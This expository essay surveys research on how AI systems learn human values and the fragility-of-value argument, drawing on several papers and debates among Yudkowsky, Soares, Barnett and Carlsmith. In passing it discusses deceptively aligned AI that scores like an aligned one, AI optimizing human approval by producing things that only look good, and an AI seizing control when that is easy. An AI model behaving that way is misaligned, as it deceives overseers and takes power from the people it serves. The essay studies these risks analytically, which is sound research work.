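People can convey what they want in other ways than by labelling examples. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a group of N agents, some human and some AI, that can exchange any messages they like about M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of a task from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and information, and must communicate until their estimates of each objective's expected score differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

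Nayebi proves that for some objectives, every method of communicating takes at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. In the proof, each agent has a private number, and the objective is the sum of these numbers on a fixed scale. If one agent sends another too few bits about its number, too many possibilities remain for their estimates to agree. For two agents with ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is nearly six bits per objective, or about 45,000 bits for 8,000 objectives.

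The factor N² seems too high for this example. It comes from counting the bits for each pair of agents separately. The agents could instead pass a running total around the group and then send the result back, which takes only about 2N messages. The factor M is more convincing, but it depends on the objectives being unrelated, like the entries in the random table. If the objectives all followed from a few shared rules, agreeing on those rules would settle many objectives at once.

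Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, but the number of messages it may need grows in proportion to the number of possible states. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, there are more than 10³⁰ possible states. Sending that many messages would be impractical, though other methods might need fewer. Nayebi contrasts this method with an earlier result by Scott Aaronson, in which two agents start with the same prior beliefs and the number of messages they need doesn't depend on the number of states. An AI that already shares most of people's background beliefs might therefore need to hear far less from them.

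### What language models learn from ambiguous examples

When two rules fit the examples equally well, the choice between them depends on the learner. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which rule language models choose. In a typical case, a user repeatedly prefers an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The user might care about avoiding harm or might just like formal writing. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes informally or one that promotes justice and writes formally.

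The researchers took the underlying values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Crowdworkers had rated the 20 surface preferences as shallow, widely applicable and about equally appealing either way. Each of nine models answered about 12,000 questions, with 5, 20 or 40 examples before each question.

On average, the nine models predicted the choice that matched the underlying value 30% of the time, and none reached 50%. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The rate varied by value, from well below the average for some to 51% for tradition.

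The number of examples made almost no difference. The rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. We should expect this because every example repeated the same coincidence, so 40 examples ruled out no more possibilities than five did. In real data, the value and the surface preference would sometimes lead to different choices. If that happened in 1% of examples, a sample of 40 would have a 67% chance of containing no such case, and reducing that chance to 1% would take about 460 examples.

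A low rate doesn't necessarily mean the models were wrong, since someone who just liked formal writing would have made the same choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that matches the value. To remove this doubt, they explicitly told the models to follow the underlying value, but the rate rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

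The models could recognize the values when told which ones applied, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring them from choices. In one of the human checks, participants predicted the intended choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued, so this isn't a human score on the same test. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were given the examples only in a prompt. The rates may differ for newer models or for models trained on such examples.

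Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training a model on one value affects its other values. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its models should behave, and trained four open models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, using up to 5,000 examples for each. They then tested the models on about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted. A score of 0.5 meant that training on one value had corrected half of the cases in which the original model went against another value.

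The researchers wanted to predict these side effects before training. The similarity of two values' written descriptions was almost useless for this, with a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual effect. For each value, they then measured how the model's internal activity differed between responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it. The similarity of these differences between two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.45 with the effect of training. The highest possible correlation for this type of method was about 0.89.

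In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 64 different sets of six values. When the values in a set had similar internal representations, the model was more likely to keep following them after the researchers inserted a reply that violated them (a correlation of 0.43). How similar the values' written descriptions were had no significant effect.

These results suggest that a trained model fills in the missing parts of its values partly from associations it already has, whereas a learner has to guess the missing entries of the random table. Those associations can make the result better or worse than guessing. Among the studies that Liu and colleagues cite, one found that training models to be warmer made them more likely to flatter users and make errors. In another, training on insecure code led to harmful behavior in unrelated situations. But a third found that training on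 specific good traits improved models' behavior across many tests.

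## Fragility: how much value is lost when a specification has errors

Any realistic way of giving an AI human values will leave some errors in them. According to the fragility thesis, even small errors can lose most of the value. In Arbital's example, a specification with 950 of its 1,000 bytes correct might yield none of the value. Yudkowsky also compares values to a phone number, since dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

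### Boredom, reality and consciousness

Yudkowsky introduced the fragility thesis in *Value is Fragile* (2009), with three examples of minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A mind that wants the right feelings, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last kind of mind is possible.

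He claims that more than one omission would be this serious, not that every omission would be. Carlsmith, citing the researcher Katja Grace, notes that the examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Each removes a central value completely, so they are less informative about an AI that has every human value but gets bored a little too slowly.

One objection is that any efficient mind would develop boredom. On this view, boredom evolved in humans because it was useful, and a mind that tolerated repetition would fail to learn and would lose out to others. Yudkowsky replies that exploring to gain something differs from valuing novelty for its own sake. He argues that most goal-directed minds would explore for a while and then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found.

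A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a mind has a million days ahead of it, and each day it can either try a new experience or repeat the best one so far. New experiences have random scores between 0 and 1. If the best score so far is b and T days remain after today, trying something new costs about b − ½ today, because a new experience scores ½ on average. It raises the score of each later day by an average of (1 − b)²/2. Exploring therefore pays only while

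T(1 − b)²/2 > b − ½

When T is a million, the mind stops searching as soon as it finds an experience that scores above about 0.999. This takes 1,000 days on average, and the mind repeats that experience for the other 999,000 days.

A stronger version of the objection relies on competition. Parrots, dogs and people, which live long and have to learn a lot, suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins seem not to mind monotony. If powerful minds keep changing one another's environment, they will have to keep learning, and perhaps only minds that dislike repetition will stay powerful. But an AI with no rivals would not face this pressure, and even an AI with rivals would have a reason to seek new weapons and factories but not new music.

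### Fragility without complexity

Fragility depends on how the parts of a value function combine, not on how many there are. Suppose the value of a future is the sum of 1,000 equally important parts, and an AI ignores 50 of them. If those 50 fall to zero, the loss is 5%. If the value is the product of the 1,000 parts, a single part at zero makes the whole future worthless. Value functions between these extremes can also be fragile. If each missing part removes 10% of the remaining value, 50 missing parts leave 0.9⁵⁰ of the original, or about 0.5%.

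Yudkowsky holds that some parts are essential and others are not. If 10 of the 1,000 parts are essential, a specification that omits 50 at random keeps all ten about 60% of the time. If 100 are essential, the chance of keeping them all is below 1%. We therefore can't infer that small errors are fatal from the fact that values have many parts. We also need an estimate of how many parts are essential, and no measure of complexity provides one.

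A simple goal can be as fragile as any other. The goal of maximizing happiness fits on one line, and changing one sign turns it into minimizing happiness. The five invented value functions show the same thing.

| Value function | Approximate K | Example of a small error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond rule | A short program | It requires three bonds per atom instead of four | The AI makes graphite and no diamond |
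| Random table | 8,000 bits plus a short program | One entry is wrong | The AI misjudges one kind of outcome in 8,000 |
| Rulebook | 8,000 bits plus a short program | One rule is missing | Anything from ugly park benches to a future without consciousness |
| Keyed cipher | 128 bits plus a short program | One bit of the key is wrong | About half of the verdicts change |
| Replayed history | A short program | One early chance event turns out differently | Possibly the verdicts of another species |

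The random table has one of the highest complexities but is the least sensitive to a single error, while any error in the cipher's far shorter key is disastrous.

Arbital's figure of 950 bytes also depends on how the definition is encoded. Writing every bit three times would let a reader correct any single error without changing the values being specified. The shortest program for a value function has no such redundancy, so nearly any change to it alters its verdicts. This connects K to fragility, but only weakly, because K doesn't distinguish changes that alter verdicts about park benches from changes that alter verdicts about consciousness.

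### How choosing the best outcome finds the errors

After 24,000 examples of the random table, an AI still has to guess the verdicts on about 400 of the 8,000 kinds of outcome. If it picks at random from the outcomes it has classified as acceptable, its choice will be unacceptable only 2.5% of the time.

The danger is much greater if the AI looks for the best outcome instead of an acceptable one. Suppose each kind has a true score, and these scores follow a bell curve centered on zero. The AI has the exact scores for 7,600 kinds. Its scores for the other 400 are pure guesses that follow a bell curve twice as wide. The more kinds the AI compares, the more likely it is that the kind it scores highest is one whose score it guessed.

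| Kinds compared | Chance that the top-scoring kind is a guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 42% |
| All 8,000 | Over 99% |

The true score of an unknown kind is zero on average, however highly the AI rates it. An AI that searches the whole table therefore does about as well as random choice, even though it scores 95% of the kinds correctly. An AI that compares only 100 kinds does much better, because more than half the time it picks one it knows.

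The result depends on how extreme the guesses are. If their bell curve were only as wide as the true scores' curve, the unknown kinds would have a 5% chance of coming top however far the AI searched. If it were half as wide, they would almost never come top in a full search. An AI that could tell which kinds were unfamiliar could also avoid the problem by scoring them all zero.

Researchers call this effect extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls it the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong value function may agree well with the true one across familiar outcomes. But an extreme search covers a far larger space, where the agreement may break down, and the outcome it finds may be no better than a random one. Carlsmith adds that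 proponents need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

The method of search matters too. A network that generates faces produces an ordinary face at the center of its range, but searching all possible images for the one that a recognition network scores highest can produce an image no person would recognize.

We also need to know how much optimization is dangerous. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous with enough optimization. The second is that some single amount of optimization is dangerous for every misspecified goal. The first could be true even if a nearly correct goal only became dangerous with more optimization than any AI could achieve.

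### When the proxy leaves something out

Yudkowsky's examples all involve a missing value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this case mathematically. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI pursues a proxy goal that includes only some of these attributes. If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources for one in the proxy.

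Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 units of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the AI ends with about 7.1 units of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total first rose and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

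A total of 14.1 is about 30% below that of the best state, which is not catastrophic. Losses in the model can be unlimited only if two further conditions hold. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, as well-being can if people can suffer without limit. Second, the possible states that reach any given level of total value must lie within a bounded range. The second condition usually holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less benefit than the last or requires giving up more of other attributes. If each extra unit of revenue always required giving up one unit of diversity, and people valued the two equally in any amount, the AI could trade one for the other forever without doing harm.

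Values that add up can still be fragile. The 5% loss for 50 missing parts is based on the assumption that a missing part's value can't fall below zero. If it can become hugely negative, one omission can outweigh everything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the loss. If the AI keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to arrange when nobody can list the omitted attributes. People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because an AI could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before anyone reacted. But if the AI never wastes resources and works slowly enough, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most brings steady improvement, at least until other attributes matter just as much.

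Combining the two methods works best. At each step, the proxy contains only the attributes that currently matter most and least, relative to the resources they require, and the AI holds the others constant. Under some further assumptions about the shape of the trade-offs, this process leads to the best possible state, even though the AI never has a complete description of what people want. People must know what matters most at each step, and the AI must let them keep changing its goal.

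### When the proxy is almost always right

A proxy can also include everything and still be wrong about some cases. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training guarantees that the AI's value function, g, closely matches the human one, f. It calls g catastrophic if maximizing g harder and harder brings the world to the worst state according to f, whatever optimization method the AI uses.

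In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and training limits the share of states on which f and g differ. All values lie between 0 and 1. If people give no state a 1, a single error is enough to make g catastrophic. For example, suppose an AI controls two railroad switches. People give values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three safe settings and 0 to the one that makes two trains crash. If g agrees on the safe settings but gives the crash a 1, the AI will choose the crash. With a million possible states, one such error would have the same effect, although g would be 99.9999% accurate.

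A more hopeful theorem shows that if people consider n states perfect, and their values take at least three levels, a catastrophic g has to be wrong about at least n + 1 states. If g still gives any perfect state a 1, the AI might choose it. The minimum is the same if every verdict is 1 or 0. If half of the million outcomes are acceptable, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge all 500,000 of those and at least one of the others. A few errors are therefore much less dangerous for people who would be content with many different futures than for people who would accept only the best.

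But a proxy can be dangerous without meeting this strict definition of catastrophe. One error still leaves an unacceptable outcome tied for first place with 500,000 acceptable ones. An AI that broke ties at random would almost never choose the unacceptable outcome, but an AI that broke them by picking whatever was easiest to reach would choose it if it happened to be the easiest.

In their second model, the world varies continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. Training makes it unlikely that f and g differ by more than a small tolerance on a randomly sampled state. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic g always exists, however small the tolerance and the probability of exceeding it. They construct it by adding a thin spike to f at the worst state, where g rises to 1. A thin enough spike takes up so little of the space that random samples will almost never land on it.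 Guarantees of low average error, like the one for learning from labelled examples, therefore can't exclude every catastrophic proxy.

A limit on the largest error anywhere would be much better. Suppose f and g never differ by more than ε, and let x be the AI's choice and y the best outcome for people. Then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ f(y) − 2ε

so people lose at most 2ε. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, the researchers accept that such a limit excludes the worst proxies. But they doubt that anyone could guarantee it, because a tiny region that nobody has checked can contain a huge error.

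In a third model, the proxy includes every attribute that people care about but weighs them differently than people do. Suppose a restaurant's owners want an AI to balance the number of meals it serves against customer satisfaction. Optimizing any proxy that favors more of both leads to an efficient outcome, where the AI couldn't increase one without reducing the other. One efficient outcome has the most possible meals and no satisfaction, and some proxy ranks it highest. The worst result of optimizing such a proxy is therefore the efficient outcome that people like least. That is the worst of all possible outcomes only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

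All these theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spike as unnatural. We could estimate the likelihood by assuming that training favors proxies with short programs, but Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of programming language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as we like. K also depends on this choice, so we can't use it to give exact figures for a single value function.

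### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about people's true values a proxy must contain to be safe. They compare two robots that have no information about those values. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is likely to be catastrophic. The danger comes from competence, so a proxy is safe only if an AI that maximizes it does clearly better than one that maximizes a random goal.

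Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy contains:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(t, q)

D(t, q) = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

Here t is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and q is roughly the value that results from maximizing a random goal, with an allowance for variation. Each outcome has some chance of being within a capable AI's reach, averaged over the environments the AI might face, and p is the highest of these averages. If t = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits.

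The factor 1/p arises because the designer writes the proxy before the AI learns about its environment. The AI may be unable to bring about a particular safe outcome, so the designer has to describe about 1/p of them before the AI can expect to reach one. For an AI that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

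The proof assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. The true value function is then a random table with a separate entry for every outcome. Marklund and colleagues call this assumption a limitation, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. A proxy can't contain more information about people's values than the values themselves contain. If the true values are the 8,000-bit rulebook, a perfect proxy needs only 8,000 bits from the designer, however many outcomes there are. The earlier estimate for one person's genome and lifetime experience was about four gigabytes. If that is even roughly right, no proxy for one person's values could need millions of terabytes. The theorem shows what follows if values are enormously complex, but it gives no evidence that they are.

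A second theorem allows some generalization by grouping outcomes into kinds. Outcomes of the same kind have the same value, and the values of different kinds are independent. The number p is now the chance that the AI can bring about at least one outcome of the most attainable kind. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly changes the bound, because similar outcomes are probably all attainable or all unattainable.

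This seems doubtful for broad kinds. Suppose a kind contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the bound in the example falls from 4 million bits to about six. Real outcomes lie between full independence and full dependence. But if people's values depend on broad features, such as whether anyone suffers, a capable AI will usually be able to reach an outcome with the right features.

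Marklund and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't assume independence. Given even a small amount of information about people's values, there is a proxy that improves on the best uninformed behavior, as long as the AI optimizes it weakly enough. Their model penalizes the AI for departing from its starting behavior. Developers often train language models in a similar way, keeping the model close to an earlier version of itself. The table search shows why this can help, since comparing 100 kinds gave a better result than comparing all 8,000. But an AI restricted in this way also misses some very good outcomes.

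### How far the argument reaches

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, gives a broader definition that applies to any two agents. Value is fragile if a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values would be quite bad by the standards of another agent whose values are slightly different. Both agents' values here are the ones they would hold after reflection. The definition leaves open whether reflection would make different people's values converge. They might converge from many starting points, even if any small difference that remained would be disastrous.

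Carlsmith gives several cases in which the claim is false. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied by a future that another agent had filled with paperclips, although the reverse isn't true. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might accept a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, since none of them suffer. And an agent that puts some weight on what others want could leave them well off, especially if they need only a small share of the available resources.

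Carlsmith also thinks that the usual example of paperclips makes fragility look more plausible than it is, because a paperclip maximizer's values are very different from ours, not slightly different. A better test would be an AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had slightly wrong concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before its behavior became unacceptable. Powerful agents also may not optimize a single function as hard as they can. Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for the common hope that a future with several competing powers would be safer. A universe divided between agents that want paperclips and agents that want staples is no better for us than one with only paperclips.

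Fragility could also affect how an AI behaves before it has much power. If an AI would see almost no value in a future run by humans, it has more reason to risk trying to take control. But if taking control were very easy, even an AI that would get 99% of what it wanted from a human future might take control to get the last 1%. Carlsmith therefore thinks the argument that an AI would take over if doing so were easy doesn't depend on fragility, though the argument that we would dislike the result does.

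In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the argument to people, since extremal Goodhart isn't restricted to AIs and human values differ too. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine, two of the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, agree with negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering, about most everyday choices. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Even two people who wanted to maximize pleasure might define it slightly differently. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after a book changes their mind.

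Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He expects many people, given such power, would produce a future far better than paperclips. Proponents of fragility could say that human values would converge on reflection, but he calls this a strong and convenient claim that nobody has yet defended. If small differences between people aren't disastrous, the reasons may also show which differences between people and AIs are tolerable.

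Carlsmith also points out that people have never relied on having identical values. They live together partly because laws, institutions and rivals prevent any one person from optimizing the whole world. On this view, much of the danger comes from giving any agent unlimited power. But he warns that dividing power among many AIs wouldn't protect people if all the AIs were indifferent to them.

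## Whether learnability undercuts the fragility argument

The fragility thesis is usually one step in a longer argument that powerful AI will turn out badly by default. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human values take many bits to describe.
2. An AI's goals won't contain all those bits by default.
3. Goals that lack some of the bits are a bad proxy for human values.
4. An AI that optimizes a bad proxy strongly enough will lose most of what people value.
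5. So the default outcome is bad.

AIs can learn values from data, which is an objection to the second premise. It does not affect the first, because the 8,000-bit rulebook is the same length whether or not a system can learn it. Nor does it affect the fourth, which is about what happens once the goals are already wrong. It affects the third only indirectly. A system that has learned most of the rulebook from examples lacks the rules that its examples never tested, and those could be trivial or essential.

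The first premise matters to the argument mainly because it supports the second. Simple goals can be fragile too, but builders could type in a simple goal, or training could arrive at it by luck. Neither is likely for a goal that takes thousands of bits to specify unless there is a source for those bits, and the obvious source is data about people.

Much of the disagreement is about where the bits have to end up. They can be in an AI's world model, which lets it predict what people will approve of, in an evaluator that people can ask whether an outcome is good, or in the goals that determine what the AI does. Suppose a system has learned all 200 rules and applies them correctly whenever someone asks, but chooses its actions to get the highest marks from its graders. Its world model and its answers contain all 8,000 bits, but its goal contains only a pointer to the graders.

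### Barnett's case from GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had made a good evaluator much easier to obtain than Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had implied. He said GPT-4 could already tell people which outcomes were good about as well as an average person could, at least for outcomes described in text. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model about any outcome and use the answers as an adequate value function.

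He granted that MIRI had never expected AIs to be unable to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. He argued that an AI which merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave its judgments openly. Builders could use those judgments as the goal for another machine, though they would still have to make that machine pursue it.

Barnett quoted a 2016 paper as evidence of MIRI's earlier views. In it, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett also cited a 2017 talk about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares had called this fairly realistic, because the broom's objective left out everything else Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at such a task. A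 colleague who had worked on MIRI's accounts of the example replied that it was a toy problem about theory. The colleague said it illustrated that nobody could write a simple formal description of a process that fills a bucket without major side effects, and that a language model that fills buckets sensibly doesn't provide one.

Whoever is right about the history, Barnett's conclusion is narrow. He held that the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn human values, because programmers can't write them out by hand. Arbital's thesis, which excludes indirect methods from the start, is much the same. In the terms used earlier, Barnett accepts that K(V) is large and argues that K(V|D) has turned out to be small.

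### Getting the bits into the AI's preferences

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes a person would approve of. In his later note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he again distinguished predicting human values from putting them into an AI's preferences. On this view, the process for putting anything there is unreliable. It becomes harder and more dangerous the more bits it has to transfer, and a perfect evaluator outside the AI wouldn't reduce the number of bits.

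A defender of his view argued that preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs. When an AI has false beliefs, reality "bites back". A defect in reasoning that spoils its economics will probably spoil its biochemistry too, so almost any difficult task exposes the defect. Builders can therefore supply good methods of reasoning and some basic knowledge instead of a long list of economic facts, and the AI will work out the rest. But caring less about human welfare doesn't make an AI worse at astrophysics. An AI with half of the important capabilities also has a use for the rest, while acquiring half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the other half. The defender concluded that complexity multiplies the difficulty but isn't its source.

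Another participant, 1a3orn, answered that training corrects a system on whatever its trainers choose to score. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, training penalizes acting wrongly as much as believing falsehoods. The corrections also become finer as training goes on. A system that has learned never to lie will score worse when the examples include lying to Nazis to protect someone, so training will push it to learn the exception.

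This is a good answer to the claim that nothing pushes a system with half of human values toward having all of them. However, the scores depend on behavior, so, as the defender of Yudkowsky's view pointed out, a deceptively aligned AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would score the same as an AI with the intended goal. Training can therefore supply the bits needed for good behavior on the cases it covers without putting them in the system's goals. Whether it also puts them there depends on which goals training favors, that is, on how K(V|W) compares with the complexity of rival goals.

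Others doubted the distinction between predicting values and having them. One participant asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences, and what observation would count against this. Stephen McAleese pointed out that developers often build a reward model, the network that scores another model's answers during training, from a pretrained language model. The reward model should then contain all of the language model's information about human values. The bits that specify those values can therefore get from a world model into the training signal, but this does not put them into the goals of the system being trained.

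Vojta Kovarik accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but he thought the problem was making powerful AIs care robustly. Such AIs would have to care about nothing else that conflicted with human preferences, generalize correctly to new situations, and hold up under much more optimization. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

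### From judging dilemmas to choosing a future

Soares agreed that GPT-4 could answer ethical questions about as well as ordinary people, but he didn't think such questions tested the hard part. Knowing that you should call an ambulance when someone is in labor and your car has a flat tire doesn't identify which concepts would be safe for a superintelligence to optimize.

An evaluator can be excellent at judging plans people write and nearly useless for choosing among plans an AI finds by search. Suppose it approves every good plan and one in every 10,000 bad plans. If people wrote the plans and half of them are good, 99.99% of the plans it approves are good. Now suppose an AI searches a much larger space in which only one plan in a million is good. Out of each million plans, the evaluator approves the good one and about 100 bad ones, so an AI that picks an approved plan at random gets a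 good one only about 1% of the time.

This can happen whenever the search proposes plans that people wouldn't have thought of, even if the search isn't hostile. Soares recalled an older example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI is uncertain whether its objective is what people value or what they approve of. It builds something that looks good to people but isn't. They rate it highly, and the AI concludes that its objective is approval.

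Barnett thought Soares was underestimating GPT-4, which seemed to him to grasp many of the subtleties of human morality. He argued that if ordinary people can tell what is worth optimizing, GPT-4 nearly can too. He asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that humans could do but models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares replied that ordinary people can't directly tell what is worth optimizing either, at least not in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimizer. He said sufficiently careful people can do it indirectly, by describing a process for finding out what is good.

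As a test, he proposed training a model only on pre-1990 text, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition. Even success wouldn't have settled the matter for him. If the AI deferred to a language model's idea of a human, he expected small flaws in that model's picture of how people reflect to grow into large differences in the final goals. Deferring to an actual careful person would probably turn out much better.

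Soares also conceded that, if indirect methods work, he didn't think learning values was all that hard. He put the whole task of choosing something worth optimizing at under a fifth of the alignment problem, and thought aiming an AI at any chosen goal was far harder. He had stressed the fragility of value because it was the easiest first step for newcomers. On this account, learning removes much of the difficulty that complexity was supposed to create, but most of the alignment problem remains.

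### The phone call and the shared world model

One participant summed up Barnett's position as a very short program that asks GPT what's good. Bensinger replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. That program is also short, since even a specific ten-digit number takes only about 33 bits, but nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem.

Bensinger's example shows that a low K(V|D) isn't enough to undercut the fragility argument. The phone network gives a programmer access to a brain with a full set of human values, just as GPT-4 gives access to a model of them, so both make the specification short. To do more than that, GPT-4 would have to help in a way that a phone call doesn't, and Bensinger asked for a specific proposal for how it would.

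Several people argued that including a language model in the AI does help. A person guiding a superintelligence by phone would know little about the decision, couldn't take in all the relevant facts, and would be slower and less intelligent than the system they were trying to guide. A language model that is part of the AI has none of these disadvantages. One participant compared it to a person as intelligent as you are, plugged into your brain, who could follow your whole train of thought. Another said more generally that earlier writers expected builders to make an AI from parts with no connection to human values. The AI would work out those values only once it was running, too late for its builders to point to them. Language models have the relevant concepts before anyone gives them a goal, so builders can refer to those concepts during training.

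The counter-reply answers the objection about speed and context well, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that an AI can hear good advice and ignore it. The phone call has the same problem, since nothing makes the caller follow the person's advice. If the AI's goals and its moral knowledge use the same internal concepts, connecting them might take very few bits, as Carlsmith estimated, but someone still has to make the connection and check that it holds.

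Yudkowsky doubted that everyday moral concepts were the ones to connect. He would rather give an AI goals such as having a low impact and accepting correction, and he thought the training data lacked these concepts because people don't have those values. Another participant objected that people also discuss these ideas, so a model can learn them from text. That seems right as far as knowledge goes, because the writers don't need to hold the values themselves.

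Another suggestion was to make AI systems reason in written language, so that people could read their reasoning and catch mistakes. Yudkowsky thought the success of deep learning was very bad news for alignment because trained networks are so opaque, but that language models improved matters slightly if human sentences could play an essential part in their reasoning.

### The argument restated for newer models

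Both sides have restated their case since GPT-4. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how opinion has shifted since 2019, when Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three leading AI researchers, debated whether AI could ever learn human values. The most advanced systems then learned by trial and error, a process that didn't involve human values. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Language models learn from human text instead, and some researchers now think alignment is mostly solved.

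*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* defends that optimism, arguing that AIs are, by and large, coming to do what their users intend. It contrasts the classic story, in which optimizing a proxy would give AIs values that humans don't share, with the AIs we actually have, which it describes as "really nice and somewhat naive". Such behavior is evidence against the premise that goals lack the right bits by default. It is weaker evidence about strong optimization, because a system can be pleasant to work with and still have goals that would lead to bad results if it had far more power.

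Pessimists commonly reply that the models have learned to pursue things that usually accompany what people value. Pursuing those things would conflict with what people value only under extreme optimization, so both sides expect good behavior under ordinary conditions. The reply is therefore hard to test, and the best available evidence comes from less extreme conditions.

Carlsmith questions a later step. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly that machine learning will produce superintelligences with alien motivations, and that disaster will follow. Carlsmith said in a talk that such motivations don't logically entail disaster. An AI that had them might still behave safely if they didn't lead it to seize power.

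### What models say and what they do

If knowledge of values controlled behavior, a model's stated values should predict its choices. Researchers have found that they predict them poorly.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Each answer option expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. Ten language models and 47 people answered questions from this set and completed a standard questionnaire about what they valued. The models' choices expressed nearly the same average priorities as people's choices, with a correlation of 0.99. But the correlation between the values models stated and the values their choices expressed was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people.

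The near-perfect match supports Barnett's claim that models can represent an average person's values. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares only ten averages, and the answers to individual questions could still differ widely. An average person is also a poor guide to particular people, since correlations between pairs of participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

People had nearly the same gap between statements and choices as models did, so the weak correlation doesn't set models apart. The choices also involved little action, because choosing an answer on a questionnaire is still a kind of statement. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes somewhat closer to behavior by comparing the values models expressed with the dialogue they then wrote in 4,941 scenarios. There was a mismatch even when the models reasoned explicitly about values first.

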